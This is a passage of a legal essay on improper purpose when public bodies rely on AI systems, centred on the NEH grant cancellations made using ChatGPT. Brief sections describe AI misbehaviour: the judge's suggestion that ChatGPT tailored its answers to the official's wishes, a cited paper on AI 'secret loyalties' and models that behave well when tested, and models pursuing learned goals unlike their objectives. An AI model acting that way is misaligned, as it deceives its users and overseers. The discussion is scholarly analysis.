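The second stage began on 12 March, when Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created that year to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or had experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

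He then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had marked "not applicable", using the same prompt each time. The prompt read, "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..." Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. The different answers for these last two projects are worryingly similar to the different scores for the two stallholders in the market example, who have the same inspection record.

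Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets with columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff ratings. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its rationale showed no DEI component, but added "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent out the notices under McDonald's name, from an address outside the agency. The version quoted in the judgment mentioned the President's agenda and fiscal priorities, but not DEI or ChatGPT. In all, DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40.

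### The ChatGPT defence

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. First, Congress had given authority over NEH grants to the chairperson, not DOGE, but Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions. Second, the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by penalising grantees for the views their projects seemed to express and for their association with the Biden administration. Third, they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants according to race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. She declared that the cancellations had no legal effect and ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but did not order it to pay any money immediately.

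The finding about authority has little to do with AI. Like Duplessis in the Quebec liquor case, Fox and Cavanaugh made a decision that was someone else's to make, and they would have lost on that ground even if they had chosen the grants without ChatGPT. Their use of ChatGPT did matter to the other two findings.

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out how a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". The judge scathingly rejected this argument, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase blaming the devil, and to the excuses lawyers could make for filing briefs full of case citations that a chatbot had invented.

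Her reasons were mostly about what the officials had done. They had selected the tool, written the prompt, made any relation to DEI the test, and then adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could identify any grant that Fox had let continue because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale after reading it.

When lawyers questioned Fox, he also defended the answers as his own opinion. One grant was for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, and he testified that it was "inherently related to DEI". Another was for a film about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. He agreed that this was DEI too, because it was "focused on a singular race".

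ChatGPT's mistakes did not help the government either. The government's lawyers opposed a class action, arguing that a court would have to examine each grant to decide whether it involved DEI. McMahon replied that the label's accuracy did not matter, because the label led to cancellation whether or not it was right. She relied on *Heffernan v City of Paterson* (2016), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a claim by a police officer whose superiors had demoted him because they wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. He had only been collecting a campaign sign for his mother, but they had still meant to punish political activity. By the same reasoning, a council that sets out to punish complainants has an improper purpose even if its software confuses two traders and the council punishes the wrong one.

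The judge also suggested that ChatGPT might have detected from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and tailored its answers to suit him. She inferred this from the poor quality of the rationales and cited no test of the model. Her conclusion did not depend on this suggestion, since the officials would have been just as responsible for answers without that bias.

### How far the ruling goes

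In this case the humans had stated their criterion openly in the President's orders, the prompt and the spreadsheet headings, and DOGE later announced on social media that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". The judge did not have to infer their purpose from a pattern of outputs. In the market example, there may be no document in which anyone at the council mentions complaints.

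The equal protection finding comes closer to that situation. Fox asked ChatGPT about DEI without mentioning race, but in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's rationale rested on the race, sex or other protected trait of the people a project was about. Fox testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Taken by itself, that sentence would make a public body answerable for whatever its system relied on, including factors nobody had asked it to consider.

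There are two reasons to read that sentence narrowly. The judge did not need so broad a rule, because Fox had also searched for words such as "Indigenous" and "immigrant" himself and had endorsed ChatGPT's reasoning under oath. And American courts examine any official sorting by race very strictly, whatever its purpose. The sentence therefore makes the government responsible for a criterion, which is not the same as a purpose. It would help the fruit seller show that the council had weighed an irrelevant consideration by counting her complaint against her, but it would be less help in showing that the council wanted to punish her.

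The judge did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal statute on judicial review. Supreme Court orders in 2025 had made it doubtful whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and she could give the same remedy on the other grounds. She also did not consider improper purpose as a separate common-law ground, which an English or Australian court would do.

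An English court would probably have found an improper purpose on the same facts. Congress had told NEH to support work that reflected the "diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage" and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that had traditionally been underrepresented. The officials treated those subjects as reasons to cancel grants. In *Padfield*, the Minister acted unlawfully because his refusal to refer a complaint about milk prices frustrated the policy of his Act, and it is hard to see how the cancellations could have been lawful by that standard.

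Under the but-for test, the government would have a poor defence if it argued that it would have cancelled the grants marked as DEI anyway. DOGE did cancel several hundred unmarked grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, but relying on that reason would replace one improper purpose with another. A court applying the test would presumably ask what the officials would have done without either purpose.

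By August 2026 the government had appealed. Its best arguments may not involve ChatGPT, because American judges disagree about which court should hear disputes over cancelled grants and whether cutting DEI funding counts as viewpoint discrimination. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* described federal appeal judges who seemed sceptical of an Illinois charity's challenge to cuts in its education grants. In November 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about grants to researchers at the University of California. Declining a case does not decide who was right, so this settles little for NEH. An appeal court could reverse the free speech finding without ruling that officials may blame their software.

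### Five places for a purpose to enter

Fox's purpose was easiest to see in his prompt, but a body that uses an AI system also makes choices before and after it writes instructions. An improper purpose can influence any of those choices.

An improper purpose can enter when the body chooses to automate. Suppose the leader of the market council wants to get rid of stallholders who complain, but the licensing officers keep renewing those stallholders' licences because their stalls are safe. The leader buys a scoring system so that the officers no longer have a say. Something similar happened at NEH. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked fast to stop government employees "dragging their feet on cancellations", and Fox put the grants that staff had not connected with DEI to ChatGPT.

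Most bodies automate for more ordinary reasons, such as a backlog or a small budget. Those are reasons for choosing a method, and they do not make saving money the purpose of every refusal. Saving money could become the purpose if the council told the system to refuse all doubtful cases because a refusal costs less than an inspection. The council would then be using a power over safety and order to save money, much as the Home Secretary used his power over television licences to raise it.

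The next choice is which system to buy. Suppose the council tries out two products on last year's renewals. Both predict accidents equally well, but one gives complainants low scores, and the manager in charge picks it for that reason. The improper purpose is then hers, even though a developer built the feature and she never changed a setting. If she picks the same product because it is cheaper, and never notices the pattern, her choice is not evidence that she wanted to punish anyone. The vendor may have had a purpose it hid from her, which raises different questions. The difficult case is the manager who notices the pattern, regrets it and buys the cheaper product anyway. In the language of the American veterans case, she has acted in spite of the effect on complainants, not because of it.

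Written instructions are usually the best evidence of the body's purpose. If the council tells a language model to mark down anyone who has been difficult with council staff, a judge can read that instruction much as McMahon read Fox's prompt. Vague instructions are harder to deal with. The manager might ask the model to flag "troublemakers", meaning traders who fight over pitches, and the model might include traders who write to complain about rubbish. Her purpose would be proper, but the complaints would still count against the traders who made them.

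Fox also left his key term undefined, but this did not help him, because he accepted whatever meaning ChatGPT gave it. A court would want to know whether the manager looked at the results and whether she rewrote the instruction after seeing who was on the list.

The council's choice of threshold can determine whether the flaw in the system harms the fruit seller, even though a threshold looks more neutral than an instruction because it is only a number. Suppose the system scores stalls out of 100, and her complaints lower her score from 68 to 58. If the council refuses licences below 50, she keeps hers and the flaw does her no harm, but if it refuses them below 60, she loses it.

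Suppose the manager sees a list of the traders who scored between 50 and 60, recognises most of them as complainants and raises the threshold from 50 to 60. She has singled them out almost as surely as if she had typed their names. She might also have had a good reason to raise it, such as a serious accident at a stall that scored 55, so a judge would need to know what information she had when she chose the new threshold.

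Fox's prompt also set a threshold with the words "at all". If he had asked whether DEI was a project's main subject, the grant for the Boston Pops recordings might have been kept. He and Cavanaugh then attached the most severe consequence they could to a "Yes". Cavanaugh agreed in his testimony that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep.

Finally, someone must accept the outputs or decide that the system may issue them unchecked. Even if everyone has acted properly up to this point, an officer may approve a list of refusals because it would get rid of people who have been pestering him. The council has then refused those licences for an improper purpose, whatever the system was built to do.

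In a large organisation, different people often make these choices, and the person who signs the refusal may know nothing about what the others chose. The decision may still be invalid. McDonald's name was on the NEH notices, and he did not want to end several of the grants, but McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf" and looked at what Fox and Cavanaugh were trying to do. Because they were outsiders, she could also say that they had no authority. A manager who sets a threshold for the council acts within her job, which if anything makes it easier to treat her purpose as the council's.

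### The honest official who follows the output

Now suppose nobody at the council, including the officer, has a grudge against anyone. The officer sees the fruit seller's score of 58, believes it measures safety and approves the refusal. Has he adopted an improper purpose by following the system?

Psychologists would not be surprised that he followed it. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe automation bias as the tendency to trust computers too much and so give up some of one's own judgement. Researchers first identified it in aircraft cockpits, and a 2012 review of 74 papers found it fairly robust across fields.

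The evidence about officials is thinner and mixed. Kazim and Tomlinson discuss three experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in total. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant received a written evaluation of the teachers and a numerical prediction of their performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human had. In the first two experiments, this made no significant difference to how often people followed the prediction.

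In the third experiment the participants were civil servants, and they followed the algorithm's advice less often than the human's. The researchers attributed this to a scandal then in the news, in which the Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that selected benefit claimants for investigation based partly on their nationality. These results do not rule out automation bias among officials who use the same system every week and have come to trust it. But a court should not presume that an official deferred to a computer just because one was available.

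Working conditions seem to strongly affect how much people rely on automation. People rely on it more when they are juggling several tasks or when checking its answer is complicated, and they may do so even if they do not trust it much. Having too little to think about can have the same effect. An officer who has to approve two hundred recommendations in an afternoon, with no breakdown of any score, would find it hard not to rely on them. Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when a mistake would be serious, so it might help if the officer remembers that each score affects somebody's livelihood.

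Accepting an output is therefore weak evidence of what the officer wanted, because a tired person and a vindictive one may approve the same list. It also matters what the system gave the officer to accept. Courts can fairly assume that councillors adopt the reasoning in an officer's report, because they can read it. ChatGPT's rationales could also be read, and they showed that some grants were on the list because they concerned Black history. A score of 58 contains no reasoning. The officer adopted the refusal, and through him the council counted an irrelevant consideration against the fruit seller. But his own purpose was to keep the market safe, and it would be artificial to say that he took on another purpose he had no means of knowing about.

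The fruit seller would have a stronger case on other grounds. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest several that might apply to automation bias, though they say courts had not yet used them this way. An official who looks only at the score may have ignored things he had to consider, or may have failed in his duty to find out enough about the case. If he follows the system without thinking, he may have fettered his discretion, which means failing to keep an open mind when the law requires it.

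Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) for fettering. The housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on good farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court set his refusal aside because he had in effect let the other minister decide. An officer who approves every low score has let the scoring system decide in much the same way, and the fruit seller can make this argument without proving that anybody meant her harm. Kazim and Tomlinson do not list improper purpose among their grounds. They do not claim that the list is complete, but the omission makes sense because automation bias is a failure to think, which doesn't require an improper aim.

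An officer who follows the system only some of the time is in a different position. In the second Dutch experiment, the teacher with the lowest prediction had a Moroccan name for some participants and a Dutch name for others. Participants were significantly more likely to act on the low prediction when the name was Moroccan. Kazim and Tomlinson also describe research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a computer's recommendation about each defendant. The judges were more likely to override the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

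If the market officer waives low scores for traders he likes and lets them stand for complainants, the system no longer explains the result. He chose which scores to waive, and a judge could compare the two groups and ask him to explain the difference. An officer's purpose is harder to infer when he never overrides the system. McMahon treated the lack of any override as proof that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's answers as its own, but she already knew what DOGE wanted. In an ordinary licensing office, a lack of overrides could mean only that the officer trusted the computer too much.

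He cannot rely on that explanation once the fruit seller has sent him a list of the stallholders who complained and then lost their licences, all of whom had clean inspection records. If he keeps approving refusals without investigating, he may be reckless enough for an Australian court to find bad faith.

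## What if the developer built in a purpose the user did not know about?

Suppose instead that the developer built the scoring system to make traders who complain lose their licences, and nobody at the council has noticed that complainants score badly. The developer wants the council to renew its contract, and has worked out that the council judges the market partly by how many complaints come in. The council sees only a number headed "suitability". The officer who approves the decision to refuse the fruit seller a licence honestly believes that something is wrong with her stall.

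Only the council has the power, and it does not share the developer's improper purpose. To set the refusal aside on this ground, a court would have to treat the developer's purpose as the council's. Judges have done something similar in disputes about dismissals and trading software, though those cases did not involve a public body and its supplier.

### How a developer's purpose gets into a system

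A developer can give a language model a purpose by writing it into the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's question and that users do not normally see. Most chatbots run with one. The developer can rewrite it in minutes, and the change affects all users at once.

Elon Musk's company xAI has had to explain several such changes to its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Early on 14 May somebody changed the prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X, and Grok began to bring up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about other things. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy, in a statement quoted by IT-Online. According to The Decoder's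 *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized" modification, as it had in February. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

If the May change was unauthorised, the purpose belonged to somebody at xAI and not to the company, so a court could have to attribute it first to the company and then to a customer. The change was easy to notice because the replies were so odd. A similar instruction in a licensing system, such as one to treat a long correspondence with the council as a sign of disorder, might be harder to notice because it would only lower some scores.

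A developer can get the same result by choosing the training data, without writing any instruction. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* describes Amazon's attempt to build a model to pick the best job applicants. Most of the résumés it learned from came from men, and it began to penalise any résumé containing the word "women's". Amazon did not want this and abandoned the project. But a developer that wanted a biased market system could train it only on the years when a bad-tempered manager refused to renew complainants' licences. Anyone who looked through the files would find ordinary renewal decisions.

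The developer also chooses the training objective, the measure it trains the model to improve. If the objective penalises a complaint to the council as heavily as an accident, the model will learn to give low scores to the sort of trader who complains. The developer could describe this as "reducing friction" in its brochure.

The closest real parallel to the innocent council may be the American doctors who used Practice Fusion's medical-records software, which was not a trained model. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to build an alert designed to make doctors prescribe more of the kind of opioids the manufacturer sold. The alert appeared on the doctors' screens as clinical advice.

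Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warned of a much larger version of this, though they did not report an actual case. An AI system with "secret loyalties" would seem to serve its official users while covertly working for someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. If governments and armies came to depend on such systems, that person might be able to seize power. The loyalty might also spread, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The argument matters for smaller abuses too, because a developer that hides a purpose can also train the system to behave well whenever somebody seems to be testing it. A council that ran careful trials before buying might find nothing wrong, although researchers who plant hidden objectives in models as an exercise have had some success in finding them.

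### The honest manager and the hidden reason

Employment tribunals often see an honest decision-maker act on someone else's dishonest material, because the manager who dismisses an employee usually relies on what other managers have written. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019) describes an extreme example. During her trial period at Royal Mail, Ms Jhuti made disclosures that the law protects as whistleblowing. Her line manager responded by bullying her and falsely portraying her performance as poor, including in emails. The company appointed another employee to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was off work with stress, anxiety and depression and could not present her side. The decision-maker had no reason to doubt the papers and dismissed her for poor performance.

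Under British law a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal held that only the decision-maker's mental processes counted, so it treated performance as the reason for Jhuti's dismissal and ruled against her. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Wilson said that courts generally need to look only at the reason the decision-maker gave. But if someone "in the hierarchy of responsibility above the employee" decides that she should be dismissed for one reason and hides it behind an invented one, which the decision-maker then adopts, the hidden reason is the real one.

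Much of this fits the fruit seller's case. The officer is honest, the score gives him a false picture of her stall, and she cannot answer the real point against her because her refusal letter does not mention it. Lord Wilson also said that whether a company has a particular state of mind depends on the language, content and policy of the rule in question. Using a public power for a vendor's private ends defeats the policy of the rule against improper purposes as much as using it for a councillor's would.

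But the vendor is not above the fruit seller in any hierarchy. Lord Wilson's rule covers people to whom the employer has given authority over the employee, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover an outside company. He also expected such cases to be uncommon. A hidden rule in a scoring system would affect every complainant in every market that used the product, so a judge could not be reassured by an expectation that cases would be rare.

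American lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then takes them. The leading example is the US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist who had to train one weekend a month and two or three weeks a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him", and her boss, Michael Korenchuk, knew that she was out to get Staub. Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, he said, did not exist. Korenchuk later reported that Staub had disobeyed it. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, had nothing against reservists, but she fired Staub after reading his file.

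A jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a statute that forbids dismissals in which military service is "a motivating factor". An appeal court overturned the award because Buck had looked into the matter herself and not relied blindly on the supervisors.

Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court majority, first said, in the hospital's favour, that a court may not simply add one employee's bad motive to another's innocent act. If Buck had relied on a biased report whose author did not intend to get Staub fired, bias would have been a cause of the dismissal, but it would be "a considerable stretch" to call it a motivating factor. But the employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to dismissal, and the act is a sufficiently direct cause of it. The decision-maker's own judgement does not prevent liability, and neither does an investigation,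 unless it produces reasons for the dismissal unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. Otherwise an employer could protect itself by giving all dismissals to an isolated official who only reads files.

The market developer meets most of this test. It acted because of the complaints, it intended the refusals, and its scores led directly to them. An officer who glances at the file before approving the score does not break the chain of causation. But Mulally and Korenchuk were the hospital's agents. Scalia distinguished them from a trial witness, who may lie to the judge but exercises none of the court's authority. He expressly left open whether a hospital would be liable for the bias of an ordinary co-worker. An outside software company is a more doubtful case than a co-worker, who is at least on the same payroll.

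He did say, however, that an employer who relies on a biased supervisor's facts has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor. The council has delegated more, because Buck had a file to read, while the council's officer has only a number that combines the facts with a judgement about them.

Justice Alito agreed that Staub should win, but he thought that only the motive of the person who made the decision could count. In his view, if the official with formal authority merely rubber-stamps a recommendation, the employer has delegated the decision to whoever made the recommendation. He would say the same if the official had warning that the information might be tainted and did not investigate. This approach is less generous to employees, but it may suit the fruit seller better because it depends on who really decided. If the officer approved two hundred scores in an afternoon,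 the seller's lawyer can argue that the developer's system made the decision and that only the developer's aim counts. The same facts would also support the simpler argument that the decision was unlawfully delegated.

Both cases were about whether to hold an employer liable, and Alito worried about unfairness to employers who had done their best. Setting aside a refusal is milder than holding an employer liable, so a court has less reason to protect the council from the consequences of a purpose it did not share.

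### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked for a state of mind behind a computer program and found it in the person who wrote the code. The case concerned trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. One night in April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's pricing program off from outside price data, and the orders on the exchange thinned out. Quoine's software then bought ether, a digital currency, on behalf of customers at the best price available. The only offers left came from a trading firm called B2C2, whose software was offering to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades, although its own terms described filled orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

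Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. In Singapore a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A separate, more flexible rule covers a party who ought to have known of the mistake and who behaved unconscionably. But two computers had made these contracts at night, and no human on either side knew about them until later. If only knowledge when the contract was made counted, anyone who traded by computer would be immune from the rule.

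The majority, four judges according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he had written it knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price, and intending to take advantage of that. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the extreme prices in 2016 to protect B2C2 against unexpected market events. He had not assumed that only a mistake could lead to a trade at those prices. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades.

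The Singapore Court of Appeal's method is useful to the fruit seller. The court accepted that a state of mind at the design stage can count when the program acts many months later. The programmer had to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one, so by analogy the developer need never have heard of her if it meant to catch people who complain. The judges also said that a court should take later knowledge into account, such as when the person running a program discovers the problem and lets it continue in order to profit. Here, the council runs the program.

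The judgment does not settle whether an outside vendor's state of mind counts. As Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* notes, Boonen was both B2C2's owner and its programmer, so his knowledge was B2C2's on any view. The majority did rely on a 2007 English case in which insurers had used another company's program to sell policies automatically. The court held the insurers bound by each policy even when they did not yet know it existed. But the insurers had set the criteria the program applied. The case shows that an organisation can be bound by what another company's software does on its behalf, which the council would hardly dispute, but it does not attribute the software company's private aims to the insurers.

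The majority also tied its approach to deterministic software. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. Some trained models meet the first half of that definition. A finished scoring formula will give the fruit seller 58 every time if her details stay the same. Boonen's program is different because he chose the price himself and could explain in court why. Nobody picks the weights of a trained model in that way. If complainants score badly, the developer may be as surprised as anyone, and there may be no answer to why somebody made the system do that. The trial judge, whose decision the Singapore Court of Appeal largely upheld, expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence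 that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

The difference shrinks when the developer acted deliberately. A hidden instruction to mark down complainants is a choice much like Boonen's of price, and a judge can ask the person who wrote it what it was for. Even then, the output is less reliable evidence of what that person wanted. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) covers another episode, in July 2025, after which xAI removed an instruction from Grok's prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". A developer might ask for a slight preference and get a much stronger one. A developer that uses training data or rewards knows roughly what result it is aiming at but not how the model will get there. That should be enough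 if only the type of result matters.

Lord Mance dissented. He thought it made no sense to ask what Boonen had believed the year before about trades that nobody could have predicted. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have thought. The answer was obvious, because B2C2 itself had recognised a breakdown as soon as it saw the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since no third party had been affected and B2C2 would lose only a windfall.

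Lord Mance's approach would let a court decide the case without considering the developer. Suppose someone shows the council exactly how the fruit seller's 68 became 58. Any honest licensing officer would see at once that the refusal could not stand. If the council defends it anyway, it is trying to benefit from something it now knows to be wrong, and a judge can hold that against the council without making any finding about the developer's state of mind. But Lord Mance was adapting a flexible rule about fairness between two traders. Improper purpose normally concerns why a body made its decision, and what it would have thought later does not obviously answer that question. His test is also better at showing that a decision was a mistake than that it had a purpose.

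### Can an outsider misuse a power it does not hold?

The council's best argument is that a vendor is a private company with no power over market licences. It therefore cannot misuse that power and can only deceive the body that holds it.

Suppose a rival trader sends the council a convincing but false report that the fruit seller stores leaking gas bottles under her stall, and the council refuses her licence because of it. She may be able to challenge the refusal because the council got its facts wrong or did not let her respond, but few lawyers would say that the council acted for the purpose of helping the rival. If the rival's purpose does not become the council's, it is unclear why the AI vendor's purpose should.

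The reply is that the council chose to depend on the vendor. The council is supposed to weigh a rival's letter against all the other evidence, but it has contracted the vendor to do part of its own job, which is deciding what counts for and against a trader. Duplessis also supplied a purpose from outside, although the official in his case knew whose wishes he was carrying out. If a vendor's purpose could never count, a council could make itself safer from challenge by paying a vendor to make its judgements and asking no questions, much like the employer in Scalia's example who leaves dismissals to an isolated official.

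The Regulatory Review reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an AI system considers a factor that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, and the agency relies on the system's recommendation, then the agency has relied on that factor too. The agency may have no way of finding out, because licence terms often leave the vendor in control of the system's design and training data. The essay suggests looking to the older literature on outsourcing government work. Its argument that the agency relied on the factor is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the agency shares the aim of whoever put the factor there.

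How far the reply succeeds probably depends on how much judgement the council handed over to the system. If the system issues refusals by itself, the only reasons for a refusal come from the developer's design, and it would be odd to say that the refusal had no purpose when the developer deliberately gave it one. If an officer inspected the stall and found a blocked fire lane, the refusal has a purpose of its own, and the developer looks more like the rival with his false report. In the many cases between these two, a judge would probably prefer to say that the council took an irrelevant consideration into account, which gets the fruit seller a new decision without a new rule of attribution.

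### What vendors have to disclose

How far a council can claim innocence also depends on what it could have found out when it bought the system. The US federal government now has rules on this that deal directly with purposes developers hide. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires truthfulness and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) quotes the order's rule that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a language model's outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

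Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies in a memo what to request from vendors under the order. At a minimum, they must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, its training or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompts, bias test results, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. It can also ask what a reseller has added to another company's model. But agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

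A request for system prompts would have uncovered something like the May change to Grok if the vendor had answered honestly and the agency had asked again after the change. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only "to the extent practicable". Self-evaluation is especially weak here because a developer that has deliberately hidden a purpose also describes the model. Vought accepts that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information available will depend on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

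In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, worked on turning the principles into a contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft kept both principles but exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA also asked for comments on the risk that changes to a model controlled by a foreign owner "could covertly affect" government decisions.

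The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users ask it for facts or analysis. They must tell the government within seven days of a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or that weakens the model's safeguards. The government may run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), adds that contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and that formal rulemaking will follow.

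The federal rules would not help the fruit seller much, even if her council had copied them. They are mainly about language models, so a statistical score could fall outside them. A secret penalty for complaining about rubbish collection is not obviously partisan or ideological, and a developer could mark her down while keeping its product neutral between political parties. The exception for judgements that the user can readily see protects the agency, which is the user, rather than the person whose licence is at stake. The seven-day period is also long, because an officer can approve two hundred refusals in an afternoon.

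Disclosure rules may affect her case more by weakening the council's excuse that the purpose was the vendor's alone. If the council's contract entitled it to see the system prompt, and the prompt mentioned complaints, the council will struggle to make that excuse. A council that suspected something and chose not to ask is in no better position. In the cryptocurrency case, Lord Mance said that shutting one's eyes to the obvious is best treated as actual knowledge.

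## Can an AI model have a purpose of its own?

In the cases so far, any improper purpose belonged to a person, such as a councillor, a manager or a programmer. Suppose nobody at the council or the developer wanted traders who complain to lose their licences. The developer was trying to make markets safer, and the council asked for judgements about safety and order, but the system still recommends refusing the fruit seller because she complains. If there is an improper purpose here, it can only be the model's. Computer scientists have written definitions of intention that a machine could satisfy, though philosophers disagree about whether such a machine would really have a purpose.

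### Training objective, instructions and learned goal

An AI system's "goal" may mean its training objective, its instructions or its learned goal. The training objective is the score the developer adjusted the model to raise. The instructions are what the council tells the finished model to do. The learned goal is the outcome the trained model actually steers towards, which nobody writes down.

A model can steer towards something other than its training objective or its instructions, even when everyone has acted properly. Suppose the developer trains a model on simulated markets built from old records, and scores it on how few accidents happen each year. In those records, the traders who complained were mostly the ones with broken paving or bad wiring on their pitches, so removing them reduced both complaints and accidents. A model that learned to reduce complaints would score almost as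 well as one that learned to reduce accidents. The council then installs the model and tells it to recommend refusals only for reasons of safety and order. But in this market people complain about rubbish. The model recommends refusing the fruit seller and others like her, and complaints fall while the number of accidents stays the same. The training objective and the instructions were both proper, but the model steers towards fewer complaints.

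Something similar happened in a video game called CoinRun, in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by di Langosco and colleagues, who trained a model on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the model ignored it and continued to the end of the level. A model trained with the coin in many different places went to the coin. Both models had the same training objective, but only the one with varied training learned it as a goal.

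Many systems have no learned goal. A simple scoring formula adds up the fruit seller's details and returns 58. It may lower her score because of her complaints, but it does not compare the consequences of refusal and approval, so it is not directed at any outcome. A model that learned from the results of its own choices, or a language model that carries out a task over many steps, is more likely to have a purpose of its own.

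### Would it have done the same anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with an agent that has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, about what each possible action would lead to. The agent's utility function gives each result a number for how good it would be for the agent. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the results. Ward and colleagues use a similar framework.

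Both papers use much the same test for intention. An agent intends an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them.

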